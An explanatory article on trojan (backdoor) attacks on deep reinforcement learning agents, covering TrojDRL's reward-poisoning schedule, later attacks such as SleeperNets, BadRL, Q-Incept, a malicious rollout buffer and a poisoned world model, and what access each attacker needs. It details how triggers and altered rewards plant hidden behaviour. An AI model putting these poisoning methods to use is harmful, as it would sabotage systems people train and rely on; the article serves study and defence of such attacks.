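# Trojan attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies during online training

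## What is a trojan in a reinforcement learning policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker plants in the policy during training. It appears only when the observation contains a signal the attacker chose, called the trigger, and otherwise the policy performs its intended task.

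The first published demonstration, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), used Atari games, including Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The researchers trained a Breakout agent while tampering with 20,000 of its 80 million training states, or 0.025%. On ordinary screens, the agent lasted an average of 660 states before losing a life, compared with 613 for a cleanly trained agent, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the researchers added a patch of three by three pixels to the top-left corner of the screen, the tampered agent lost a life after 24 states, roughly the time the ball takes to return to the paddle once, while the clean agent lasted 723. Across the six games they tried, the tampered policies took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

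### States, returns and advantages

At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ, which is a single number, and the next state. In Atari games, the state is usually the last four screen images, shrunk and converted to grayscale. The actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. The policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as losing the game.

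The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s.

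Suppose the ball in Breakout is falling just to the right of the paddle and γ is 0.9. If the agent moves right, it hits the ball and scores 1 point on the next step, so Q(right) = 0.9. If it stays, it scores nothing, so Q(stay) = 0. Suppose the current policy moves right with probability ⅔. Then V = ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.6, the advantage of moving right is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, and the advantage of staying is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Training therefore raises the probability of moving right and lowers that of staying.

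Adding a bonus of 1 to both actions raises the Q-values to 1.9 and 1.0 and V to 1.6, but leaves the advantages at +0.3 and −0.6. Extra reward changes what the agent learns only if some actions get more of it than others. An attacker who wants the paddle to stay put therefore has to raise the reward for "stay" relative to the other actions.

### Where the training data comes from

Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates the state value V. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a fixed number of actions, or at the end of an episode, a copy adds up the rewards it has just collected, adds the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and subtracts the critic's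 estimate for the starting state. The result is the advantage, which A3C uses to compute the update. A3C stores no old experience because the parallel copies supply a varied mix of states.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which also runs parallel copies of the current policy but trains on each batch of steps several times before collecting a new one with the updated policy. To keep these repeated passes from changing the policy too much, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value. A fraction of 20% scored best in the paper's tests.

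DQN has no separate policy network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to estimate Q. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves for exploration. Each step goes into a replay memory that holds the most recent million frames. For each update, the algorithm draws 32 stored steps at random and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. A stored step, including a poisoned one, can be used in many updates.

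In all three methods the agent produces its own training data, which is the main difference between a trojan in a policy and the earlier trojans in image classifiers. In the DQN paper's example, if the best action is to move left, the training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side, and if the best action switches to the right, the samples will come mostly from the right.

Trojan attacks on reinforcement learning policies descend from attacks on image classifiers such as those in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* added copies of some images to a set of handwritten digits, each copy with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a wrong label chosen by the attacker, and trained a network on the set as usual. The network's error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data. On digits with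 the bright pixel, it failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. *BadNets* also trained a detector of US traffic signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. This worked 90.3% of the time, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. Given a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

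Gu and colleagues could change the labels on their training pictures, but a game screen has no label. The agent learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions, so the attacker has to make the target action (the one the attacker wants whenever the trigger is in view) more rewarding than the alternatives. The agent also has to try that action in a triggered state before it can learn from the altered rewards. The tampering affects states without the trigger too. Because the return adds up future rewards, a bonus of 1 in a triggered state adds γ to the return of the state just before it, where no trigger was on the screen. The agent may then learn to seek out situations that lead to bonuses, which changes the data it collects next, whereas altering a picture of a stop sign leaves the other pictures in the training set unchanged.

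### The attacker's two aims

Write S for the states of the ordinary task and δ for the function that adds the trigger to a state, so that δ(s) is the triggered version of s. Let a⁺ be the target action, π⁺ the trojaned policy and π a policy that the same algorithm trains without interference. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, an attack that later sections take up in detail, state the attacker's problem as two optimisations:

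- Attack success: maximise the average, over states s, of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability of the target action in a triggered state.
- Stealth: minimise the average, over states s, of |V⁺(s) − V(s)|, where V⁺ and V are the values of π⁺ and π on the ordinary task.

The attacker produces π⁺ indirectly, by adding triggers to some states of the original task and altering the rewards or transitions around them. The victim's own algorithm then solves this modified task as it would any other. The attack works if the best policy for the modified task also meets both aims.

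A trojaned policy can play well normally and take the target action in triggered states without conflict only if triggered states never occur naturally. Otherwise the same screen would call for the target action in one case and good play in the other. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that the set of triggered states not overlap with S, the set of normal states. The SleeperNets paper notes that attacks can still succeed in practice if the trigger pattern is merely rare in normal training.

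Three measurements recur throughout the literature:

- The attack success rate is how often the policy takes the target action in triggered states.
- The benign return is the total reward the trojaned policy earns when no trigger appears, which papers often give as a percentage of a clean policy's return.
- The poisoning rate is the share of training time steps into which the attacker puts the trigger.

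An attack needs both of the first two numbers to be high, and they can come apart badly. When Rathbun, Amato and Oprea tested versions of two earlier attacks against their own, one of them produced the target action in 73.0% of triggered states on a car-racing task, but its policies earned only 26.6% of a clean policy's return, which any user would notice. The other kept the full return on a highway-merging task and produced the target action 0.2% of the time, so it had planted nothing. (Researchers do not all measure these quantities in the same way, which limits comparisons between papers.)

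Kiourti and colleagues define success by harm rather than by a target action. When the trigger is present, the trojaned policy's return should fall as far as possible below a clean policy's. The two definitions usually agree, but a target action can be harmless, as when the trigger forces "move right" and the ball is on the right. The harm-based definition also covers untargeted attacks, in which the trigger causes random actions. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, uses an even broader definition, in which the policy imitates a clean one on ordinary inputs and shifts towards some target behaviour on triggered ones. This includes both action-level trojans, which force one chosen action at each triggered step, and policy-level trojans, which switch the agent to another policy. In policies with an internal memory, such as LSTM networks, the agent can keep following the other policy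 after the trigger disappears.

### Neighbouring attacks

Trojans are easily confused with adversarial examples, which are small changes to the input that make an honestly trained network go wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained clean policies on four Atari games and then altered the screens during play. Changing each pixel by at most 0.1% of the brightness range often cut the return by half or more, although a change that small would be lost in conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker exploited an existing weakness by computing a new perturbation for each input from the gradients of the policy or a similar one. With a trojan, the attacker chooses the pattern first and teaches the policy to respond to it.

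A practical test is to show the trigger to a clean policy. One of Kiourti and colleagues' formal aims is that a clean policy should earn about the same return with the trigger as without it, and their clean Breakout agent did. When the observation is a few meaningful numbers, changing one of them can also change which action is correct. For a Bitcoin-trading task, Rathbun and colleagues added a separate on/off feature as the trigger and left the price data alone. If they had altered a price, the target action might have become the right response to the new price, and the attack would have looked more like an adversarial example.

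Reward poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) alter only the rewards during training, penalizing the agent in proportion to how far each action is from the one the attacker prefers. The agent learns to follow the attacker's policy in every state, which the SleeperNets paper calls "policy replacement". Because the bad behaviour appears in any ordinary run, a user who tests the agent on the true task can detect it. Xu and Singh point out that the user may have no such test if the rewards come from human feedback and the attacker supplies some of it, because the policy can then score well on the only measure available. A trojaned policy passes even when the user can score it on the true task, as long as no trigger appears during the test.

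An attacker can also plant a trojan by poisoning a stored dataset. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't act during training but learns from a fixed file of states, actions and rewards that someone else recorded, so the attacker can tamper with the data much as Gu and colleagues did with their digits. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) modified 10% of the data for three robot-control tasks and one driving task. The resulting agents lost only 3.4% of their normal performance on average when the trigger was absent, but a trigger lasting 20 time steps cut their performance by between 47.4% and 64.7%, depending on the task. The attack in *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) needs to modify only 5% of the data. Neither attack requires access to the training run or the environment.

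An offline attacker cannot react to the learner but has a dataset that already covers many situations. Gong and colleagues find harmful actions by training a second agent on that dataset to perform as badly as possible. They explain that this method fails online because a robot that learns to fail falls over at once and never reaches the states where its other mistakes would matter. The poisoning rates of the two settings are also not comparable, because 5 or 10% of a fixed dataset and 0.025% of 80 million newly generated steps are shares of very different totals, and the online attacker has to influence a learner whose data keeps changing.

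## How did the first attack plant a trojan in Atari agents?

In TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues used a fixed schedule to influence a learner whose data keeps changing. Before training, they chose which time steps to tamper with, spacing them evenly over the whole run. With 20,000 tampered steps out of 80 million, they altered one step in every 4,000.

TrojDRL was the first trojan attack on agents that play Atari games, but another trojan in a policy had appeared a month earlier. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained a policy with an internal memory to head for a destination the attacker chose once it had seen a trigger. The policy sometimes switched to that destination by accident, which hurt its performance even on clean inputs. Kiourti and colleagues present TrojDRL as the first attack to target a leading deep reinforcement learning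 algorithm while leaving normal play intact.

### The training run

Kiourti and colleagues describe their victim as A3C, but the code they attacked runs a close relative, parallel advantage actor-critic, which Clemente, Castejón and Chandra (2017) introduced in *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In A3C, each copy of the game updates the shared network without waiting for the others, whereas the parallel version makes one update from the whole batch after all copies have taken their steps. Clemente and colleagues ran 32 copies for five steps each, so every update used 160 steps. They shrank each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and repeated each chosen action four times.

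For a step t, the algorithm estimates the advantage as

A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

where n is the number of steps left in the batch (at most five) and γ is 0.99. The update then changes the policy's weights in proportion to A, so an advantage of zero leaves the action's probability where it was. To plant a target action, the attacker has to make this estimate positive for the target action in triggered states and negative for the others.

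The five-step window also limits the side effects. A tampered reward directly affects the estimates for only its own step and up to four steps before it, although the critic can spread some of that effect to earlier steps over many updates.

Kiourti and colleagues let their attacker change only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the game, not the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

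### The patch

To add the trigger to a state s, the attacker computes

s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

Here m is a mask of zeros and ones the same size as the state, Δ holds the trigger's pixel values, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The formula replaces the original pixel with the trigger's value where the mask is 1 and leaves the other pixels unchanged. For example, if the mask is 1 at a corner pixel with brightness 0 and the trigger's value there is 100, the result is (1 − 1) × 0 + 1 × 100 = 100. It would be 100 whatever the original brightness, so the patch looks the same on every screen.

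In TrojDRL, the mask is 1 only over the small grey patch in the top-left corner, which covers nine of the 7,056 pixels in a frame. Kiourti and colleagues chose the corner because they considered it irrelevant to play. The patch changes only the input to the policy and the critic, not the state of the game, so the best move stays the same.

### Three variants

On a tampered step, training proceeds as follows.

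1. The game produces a screen and the attacker patches it.
2. The policy picks an action from the patched screen, and the critic estimates that screen's value.
3. In some variants, the attacker replaces the action.
4. The game carries out the action and returns a reward, which the attacker overwrites.
5. At the end of the batch, the algorithm computes the advantages from the altered record and updates both the policy and the critic.

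The variants differ in steps 3 and 4:

- **Strong targeted.** The attacker overrides the agent's choice. A switch flips at every tampered step, so the forced action alternates between the target action and some other action. The target action earns +1 and the other earns −1. With 20,000 tampered steps, the agent sees about 10,000 of each.
- **Weak targeted.** The attacker leaves the action alone and waits to see what the agent does. If it picks the target action, the reward becomes +1, and otherwise −1. The attacker cannot take the patch back when the agent picks something else, and has no need to, because those steps supply the −1.
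- **Untargeted.** The attacker replaces the action with one drawn at random, each with equal probability, and sets the reward to +1 whatever it is.

"Strong" and "weak" refer to the attacker's level of access. A strong attacker might run the training on the victim's behalf, while a weak one might have compromised only the simulator.

### Why the attacker also hands out −1

The forced −1 steps are useful because of how the critic learns. If an attacker who can override actions instead forced the target action on all 20,000 steps and rewarded it every time, the attack would fail.

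Ignoring later rewards, the Q-value of an action in a triggered state is just the reward for the current step. If the attacker always forces the target action in that state and always sets the reward to +1, every return is 1, and the critic moves its value estimate V towards 1. V starts near 0, so the target action's advantage is about 1 − 0 = 1 and the update favours it. The advantage falls to 0.5 when V reaches 0.5, and to 0 when V reaches 1. The update then no longer favours the target action, because the critic has assigned a value of 1 to the triggered state itself, which makes the action only average there.

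If the attacker alternates between the target action and other actions, half the visits to the triggered state earn +1 and half earn −1, so V settles near 0. The advantage is then about 1 − 0 = +1 for the target action and −1 − 0 = −1 for any other. Because V never rises to match the target action's reward, each tampered step keeps pushing the policy toward that action until training ends.

In the weak attack, the mix of rewards depends on the policy. If the policy picks the target action with probability p, the expected reward is V = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Breakout has four actions, so an untrained policy picks the target about a quarter of the time. V is then −0.5, and the advantage is +1.5 for the target action and −0.5 for the others. When p reaches 0.9, V is 0.8, and the advantages are +0.2 and −1.8. The reward for the target action then has little effect, but picking any other action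 brings a large correction. The weak attacker therefore doesn't need to control actions, as long as the agent sometimes tries the target action.

The untargeted attack relies on the same effect that makes the targeted attack fail when every action is rewarded. If every action earns +1, V rises to 1 and every advantage falls to 0, so the rewards favour no action. The training code also contains a small bonus for random choices, which Clemente and colleagues included to stop the agent from settling too early on one way of playing. With the advantages at zero, only that bonus still acts on the policy in triggered states, and it favours an even spread of actions. In Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building, Kiourti and colleagues found that the trojaned policy did not favour any of the nine moves on triggered screens.

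They also tested the targeted attack on Breakout with 20,000 tampered steps. It failed when they left out the −1 for other actions and worked when they included it.

The printed pseudocode differs from this account. It overwrites the reward only if the step is tampered with and the agent has taken the target action, so a non-target action would keep the game's reward. The same condition would also leave most of the untargeted attack's random actions without their +1. A separate routine for setting rewards does contain the −1, but the main loop never calls it when the −1 would apply. The text, the routine and the Breakout test all support the account above, so the text is more reliable than the pseudocode. Taken literally, the pseudocode describes the attack that failed. Most steps in Breakout earn no reward, so V would settle near 0.5 instead of 0, and the advantages would be about +0.5 and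 −0.5, half as large as intended.

### What happened in the games

In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Kiourti and colleagues report results for five Atari games. In all of them, 20,000 tampered states were enough for the targeted attacks. The untargeted attack needed 80,000 to 320,000 tampered states, depending on the game, or 0.1% to 0.4% of training.

To measure the damage, the researchers put the patch on every screen starting at a random moment and counted the states until the agent lost a life. They call this count the time to failure. They also recorded how many points the agent scored in that time.

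The table gives the averages, with the points in brackets.

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (1) | 27 (1) | 32 (2) | 822 (250) |
| Q*bert | 34 (70) | 35 (658) | 68 (965) | 570 (7,890) |
| Seaquest | 33 (10) | 40 (7) | 124 (32) | 274 (220) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (2) | 140 (13) | 102 (50) | 221 (161) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (0) | 483 (0) | 446 (0) | 664 (13,870) |

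The agents took the target action almost every time in every game, but the harm varied widely. In Breakout, the action cost a life as soon as the ball came back to the paddle. In Crazy Climber, the trojaned policies stopped scoring but survived nearly as long as the clean one. The gap in survival was smaller than the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 480 states for the strong attack and 479 for the clean policy). Survival times also overlapped heavily in Space Invaders, where the score is a clearer sign of damage.

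Kiourti and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are as effective as targeted ones. Their figures support this for Breakout and Crazy Climber. But in Q*bert and Seaquest, an agent acting at random lasted two to four times as long as one stuck on the strong attacker's target action, so the targeted attack did more harm in those games.

The weak attack did nearly as well as the strong one in most games, so the attacker gained little from being able to override the agent's actions. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) later gave a reason in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Forcing an action changes how often the agent tries it during training but does not increase the action's value, and an agent that explores widely will try it anyway.

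### The schedule

Kiourti and colleagues also varied the timing of the tampering on Breakout. With the same total of 20,000 tampered states, the attack worked when they spaced the tampering evenly through training, but failed when they packed it all into the beginning, the middle or the end.

Clemente and colleagues do not explain why tampering with 20,000 steps in a row failed, but the batch size gives a clue. At their settings, 80 million steps make 500,000 updates. Twenty thousand consecutive steps fill only 125 updates, while one tampered step in every 4,000 would reach about 20,000 updates, or one in 25, spread over the whole run. Forgetting probably plays a part as well. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *BadRL* that when the trigger is a hand-made patch, continued training on clean screens tends to erase the association, so the attacker has to keep renewing it. That would explain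 the failures at the beginning and in the middle of training, but not the one at the end, where no clean training followed. There, the small number of updates seems the more likely cause.

More tampering did not help either. When Kiourti and colleagues raised the number of tampered states to 1 million, or 1.25% of training, the agent failed to learn Breakout at all, which a victim would notice at once.

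TrojDRL's schedule doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. Kiourti and colleagues call it open-loop, and they planned a closed-loop attack timed according to the agent's progress. They expected the attacker to need more computation for this, because it would require evaluating the agent repeatedly during training.

They also ran detectors built for image classifiers on their policies. The detectors did not reliably find the trojans, though one recovered something close to the patch from a targeted Breakout policy.

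TrojDRL left continuous control for future work. Its games all have a short list of joystick moves, so the attacker can check at each step whether the agent took the target action. A robot arm that can set its motors to any value in a range would almost never hit one exact target, so the +1 or −1 reward rule would need a different test.

### Later reruns

Later researchers compared their attacks with TrojDRL. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of trojans in a real wheeled robot, begins its history of the field with TrojDRL.

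The attack also works on Atari agents trained with a different learning algorithm, PPO. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues tested the weak variant with a larger patch and a slightly larger budget, 0.03% of steps. With the original poisoned rewards of +1 and −1, the attack success rate was 98.5% on Breakout and 88.2% on Q*bert. With +5 and −5, it rose to 99.8% and 98.4%. On a highway-merging task, it reached only 57.2%, even with rewards of +40 and −40. The reasons fixed rewards fail on such tasks led to a different kind of attack.

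Cui and colleagues tested TrojDRL with 0.003% of steps poisoned, about an eighth of the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues reported. It still produced the target action 99.4% of the time on Pong, but only 26.8% of the time on Breakout. So the original rate seems close to the minimum the attack needs to work reliably on at least one of their games.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato instead limited the attacker to reward values that the game itself gives. In these Atari games those run from 0 to 1, so a non-target action could earn 0 but never −1. Under this limit, TrojDRL's success rate was 22.5% on Q*bert and 4.4% on Frogger with 0.3% of steps poisoned, but 99.1% on Breakout with 0.05%. The Breakout result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a Breakout attack fails without the −1, although this test used a different learning algorithm and twice the poisoning rate. A likely explanation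 is that the attack needs a large enough reward gap between the target action and the others, repeated often enough, and that −1 was one way to create it.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato think Breakout is by far the easiest of their seven tasks to attack because single moves hardly matter in it. The player can often stand still for several steps without harm, whereas one wrong move in Frogger can end the attempt. Kiourti and colleagues tested the effects of timing and of the −1 only on Breakout, so it is uncertain how far those findings apply to less forgiving games.

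## What must the attacker be able to see and change?

TrojDRL's weak attacker succeeded without controlling the agent's actions, and later researchers have given the attacker other combinations of access, some much narrower. The kind of access determines who could carry out an attack. Anyone can publish a simulator or code library for others to download, but few people run someone else's training.

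### Four levels of access

The most powerful attacker controls the whole training process. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, consider a malicious developer who trains a policy for a customer or offers one for download. They trained two policies for simulated two-player contests such as sumo wrestling, one that plays to win and one that loses as quickly as possible. They then recorded matches in which a player switches from the first policy to the second when its opponent stands still, which is the trigger, and trained a single network to imitate the recordings. They used a single network because they assume that the customer would spot a switch between two policies in the code but not in a network's weights. In four contests, the trigger cut the trojaned policy's winning rate by 17% to 37%. Because the network learns by imitation, this attacker doesn't have to wait for an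 agent to try the losing behaviour, or reward it.

An attacker with less control can change the observations, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment, but does not change the algorithm or the network. Kiourti and colleagues gave their strong attacker this access. Their attack, TrojDRL, changes an action by forcing the agent's move during the game. Q-Incept, which Rathbun and colleagues designed to keep poisoned rewards within their normal range, instead changes the action in the stored record after the episode ends, so the new move is never played.

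TrojDRL's weak attacker changes only observations and rewards. In this case the victim runs the training and can watch it, so the attacker has more reason to be discreet. SleeperNets also changes only observations and rewards, and Rathbun and colleagues argue that controlling actions isn't worthwhile because forcing them makes an attack easier to detect and the resulting policy more conservative.

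An attacker who writes the simulator may be unable to read or change the rewards. Many robotics simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, take in an action and return the next state, and the victim's own code computes the reward. This rules out TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which must change rewards to reinforce the target action, and Q-Incept, which must also read them to find out which actions led to high returns. Daze, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues introduce in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, needs neither ability because it changes what happens after the agent acts.

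| What the attacker can change | Can read rewards | Who might have this access | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the learning algorithm | Yes | An outsourced trainer | BACKDOORL |
| Observations, actions and rewards | Yes | An outsourced trainer or a cloud host | TrojDRL (strong), BadRL (strong), Q-Incept |
| Observations and rewards | Yes | The author of a compromised library, the supplier of a tampered environment, or an intruder on the training machine | TrojDRL (weak), BadRL (weak), SleeperNets |
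| Observations and transitions | No | A simulator's author | Daze |

The simulator's author in the last row cannot alter a reward but can carry out a different move from the one the agent chose, which TrojDRL's weak attacker in the row above cannot do. The parties listed are only examples. A cloud host controls the machine, so it could probably do anything in the first three rows.

The table covers training only. Every attacker also has to make the trigger appear in the trained policy's observations, and outside a video game that can be the harder part. Wang and colleagues note that someone can drive a car into the view of a self-driving car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear, so they use an opponent's behaviour as the trigger. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes a similar limit on real robots, where an attacker can change part of what the robot observes but not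 its auxiliary readings.

### Knowing the task beforehand

In BadRL, Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker can use a simulator of the clean task for as long as necessary before the victim's training starts. The attacker trains a Q-network on it to estimate how much return the agent would lose in each state by taking the target action instead of the best one. During the victim's training, the attacker uses the poisoning budget on the states where this loss is large.

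Cui and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm or exactly how its environment works. Their example is an attacker who collects driving data in the same kind of area as the targeted self-driving car. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues describe the same requirement as full access to the victim's task, which they think an attacker is unlikely to have when the task is proprietary.

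The assumption is more demanding for some victims than for others. Anyone can download Breakout, but few outsiders could copy a trading firm's simulator. BadRL's success on Atari doesn't show whether the attack would work with an inexact copy, because on Atari the practice simulator and the victim's environment can be the same program. An attacker with only a rough copy would have rougher estimates of the loss.

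### Deciding during the episode or after it

The SleeperNets paper introduced a distinction between inner-loop attackers, who choose what to poison while the episode is running, and outer-loop attackers, who edit a finished episode before the policy learns from it. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a poisoning rate of 0.5% allows the attacker five triggered steps.

1. **Step 400 begins.** The inner-loop attacker sees the new state before the agent does and knows everything that happened in steps 1 to 399. The attacker must decide now whether to add the trigger.
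2. **The agent acts.** The inner-loop attacker sees the action and, with enough access, can replace it.
3. **The reward arrives.** The inner-loop attacker overwrites it at once, without knowing whether the agent will crash at step 410 or score at step 600.
4. **Steps 401 to 1,000 follow.** The inner-loop attacker faces the same decision at each one, with whatever remains of the budget.
5. **The episode ends.** The outer-loop attacker, who has changed nothing so far, reads the full record of states, actions and rewards. The attacker then picks five steps, adds the trigger to the stored observations and rewrites the rewards.
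6. **The policy learns.** PPO updates the policy from the altered record. DQN puts the record into its replay memory.

At step 5, the attacker can add up the rewards that actually followed each time step. SleeperNets uses those totals to set its poisoned rewards, but it chooses which time steps to poison at random. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes SleeperNets as selecting critical states, but that description fits Q-Incept better, since it looks for time steps with high returns.

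The timing also affects what the agent does. In an inner-loop attack, the agent reacts to the triggered screen, and a bad reaction can spoil the rest of the episode. An outer-loop attack doesn't disturb the episode, because the agent has already chosen its action on a clean screen. But the record then contains the target action only as often as the agent takes it in normal play. A well-trained agent will rarely take a poor action, so the record will contain few examples of one unless the attacker also rewrites the actions, as in Q-Incept.

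Rathbun and colleagues tested the value of the outer loop on their highway-merging task by giving SleeperNets the same fixed bonus and penalty as TrojDRL. SleeperNets passed a 95% attack success rate with 0.25% of steps poisoned. The weak version of TrojDRL needed 2.5% to pass 90%, and its policies lost 11% of their return. The two remaining differences were that SleeperNets added the trigger after the agent had acted and used the finished episode record to correct the reward of the step before each triggered one. The experiment does not separate their effects, but both depend on editing the episode after it ends.

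Other researchers have adopted the distinction. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on defending learned controllers in mobile networks, classes TrojDRL and BadRL as inner-loop attacks and SleeperNets and Q-Incept as outer-loop attacks. Attacks in the same class can poison very different amounts of training data. The TrojDRL variant in *ORAN-DEFEND* puts the trigger on every step of about half the training episodes, whereas the original put it on one step in 4,000.

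### Does the outer loop need more access?

The SleeperNets paper (Rathbun et al.) states that the outer loop needs the same level of access to training as the inner loop, and the Q-Incept paper repeats this. But in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the same group writes that the outer loop calls for "a more pervasive adversary", who often needs malware with direct access to the memory of the victim's machine.

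The two statements assume attackers with different access. The SleeperNets attacker has already broken into the server or desktop where the agent trains and can change both the current reward and the stored rewards, so waiting until the episode ends requires no extra access. An attacker who only supplies the simulator can alter each observation before sending it, but cannot alter data that the victim's program has already stored, and is therefore limited to the inner loop.

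The claim of equal access holds for an intruder on the training machine but not for a simulator's author or for TrojDRL's weak attacker if that attacker has access only to the environment. The Q-Incept paper excludes such cases by assuming that the attacker cannot edit the simulator's source code.

Requiring the attacker to break into the machine is a strong assumption. Gong and colleagues noted in 2022 that attacks on online training often rely on the attacker being able to hack the environment or manipulate the training process. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems as a precaution against intruders. They recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the victim can inspect, as a precaution against malicious simulators. Isolation alone would not stop a malicious simulator, because the victim would install the malicious code inside the isolated system.

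### Tampering with the supply chain

An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's own code if the victim installs a malicious component. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, TrojanentRL, in which the attacker publishes a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that holds recent observations, actions and rewards until the next policy update. Practitioners often take this component from a public repository and seldom inspect or modify it, since small code changes can hurt training.

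Similar attacks have happened in other software. Vyas and colleagues cite the torchtriton incident, where a malicious Python package exploited the order in which an installer looks for packages. They found no earlier example that targeted a component of a reinforcement learning program.

The malicious buffer checks the observations for a white patch in the corner of the screen. When it detects the patch, it alters the rewards to favour the target action, and otherwise it works normally. Vyas and colleagues compare the result to TrojDRL's weak targeted attack. (Their paper is inconsistent about the details. The main text says that the attack perturbs rewards instead of actions, but a summary table lists actions among the things it modifies.)

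They trained agents on six Atari games for 80 million steps each, poisoned 0.020% to 0.025% of the data, and compared the results with their own runs of TrojDRL. The first three columns of figures below are for TrojanentRL.

| Game | Return without trigger, as a share of a clean policy's | Fall in return with trigger | Attack success rate | TrojDRL's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
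| Breakout | 98% | 41% | 30% | 27% |
| Q*bert | 90% | 71% | 31% | 33% |
| Space Invaders | 98% | 78% | 23% | 27% |
| Seaquest | 76% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Beam Rider | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

TrojanentRL's success rate is within four percentage points of TrojDRL's in every game, which supports Vyas and colleagues' claim that it rivals the older attack. But in three of the games neither attack reliably produced the target action. In Breakout, 30% is a poor result because random play would already give about 25%. Kiourti and colleagues had reported 99% to 100% for TrojDRL on games that included these three, and Vyas and colleagues do not explain the gap. The trigger still did damage where the target action was rare, as in Space Invaders, where the agent lost 78% of its return while taking the target action less than a quarter of the time. BadRL produced the target action much more often in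 the same comparison, with 90% on Breakout and almost 100% on Space Invaders.

TrojanentRL's main advantage is that it survives full retraining. If the victim discards the policy and trains a new one from scratch, even with a different network, the buffer poisons the new run too. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack withstands every defence based on retraining or fine-tuning, provided the defender keeps using the same code. They base this on the attack's design, and report defence tests only for their other attack. Replacing the buffer with a clean copy before retraining would remove the source of the poisoning.

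Vyas and colleagues also describe their attacker as having much less access than earlier ones, which is true of how the attacker gets in. Once installed, however, the buffer handles every observation, action and reward in the run, at least as much as TrojDRL's weak attacker could access. It also holds the kind of stored record that an outer-loop attacker edits. A compromised library could therefore make outer-loop attacks possible without malware that reads the machine's memory.

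In *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tampers before the victim's training begins and supplies only a pretrained world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after each action. The victim trains a policy on the model's predictions, using its own rewards and clean data, and never encounters the trigger. The attacker shapes the model so that any observation containing the trigger leads to one chosen internal state, where the model predicts bad consequences for every action except the target action. Ordinary training then teaches the policy to take the target action in that state. In the strongest settings, the trigger controlled 100% of the steps on which it appeared, while clean-task success stayed at about 75% or more. The attacker must know how the victim will use the model, and needs a different attack if the victim plans by searching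 through predictions instead of training a policy.

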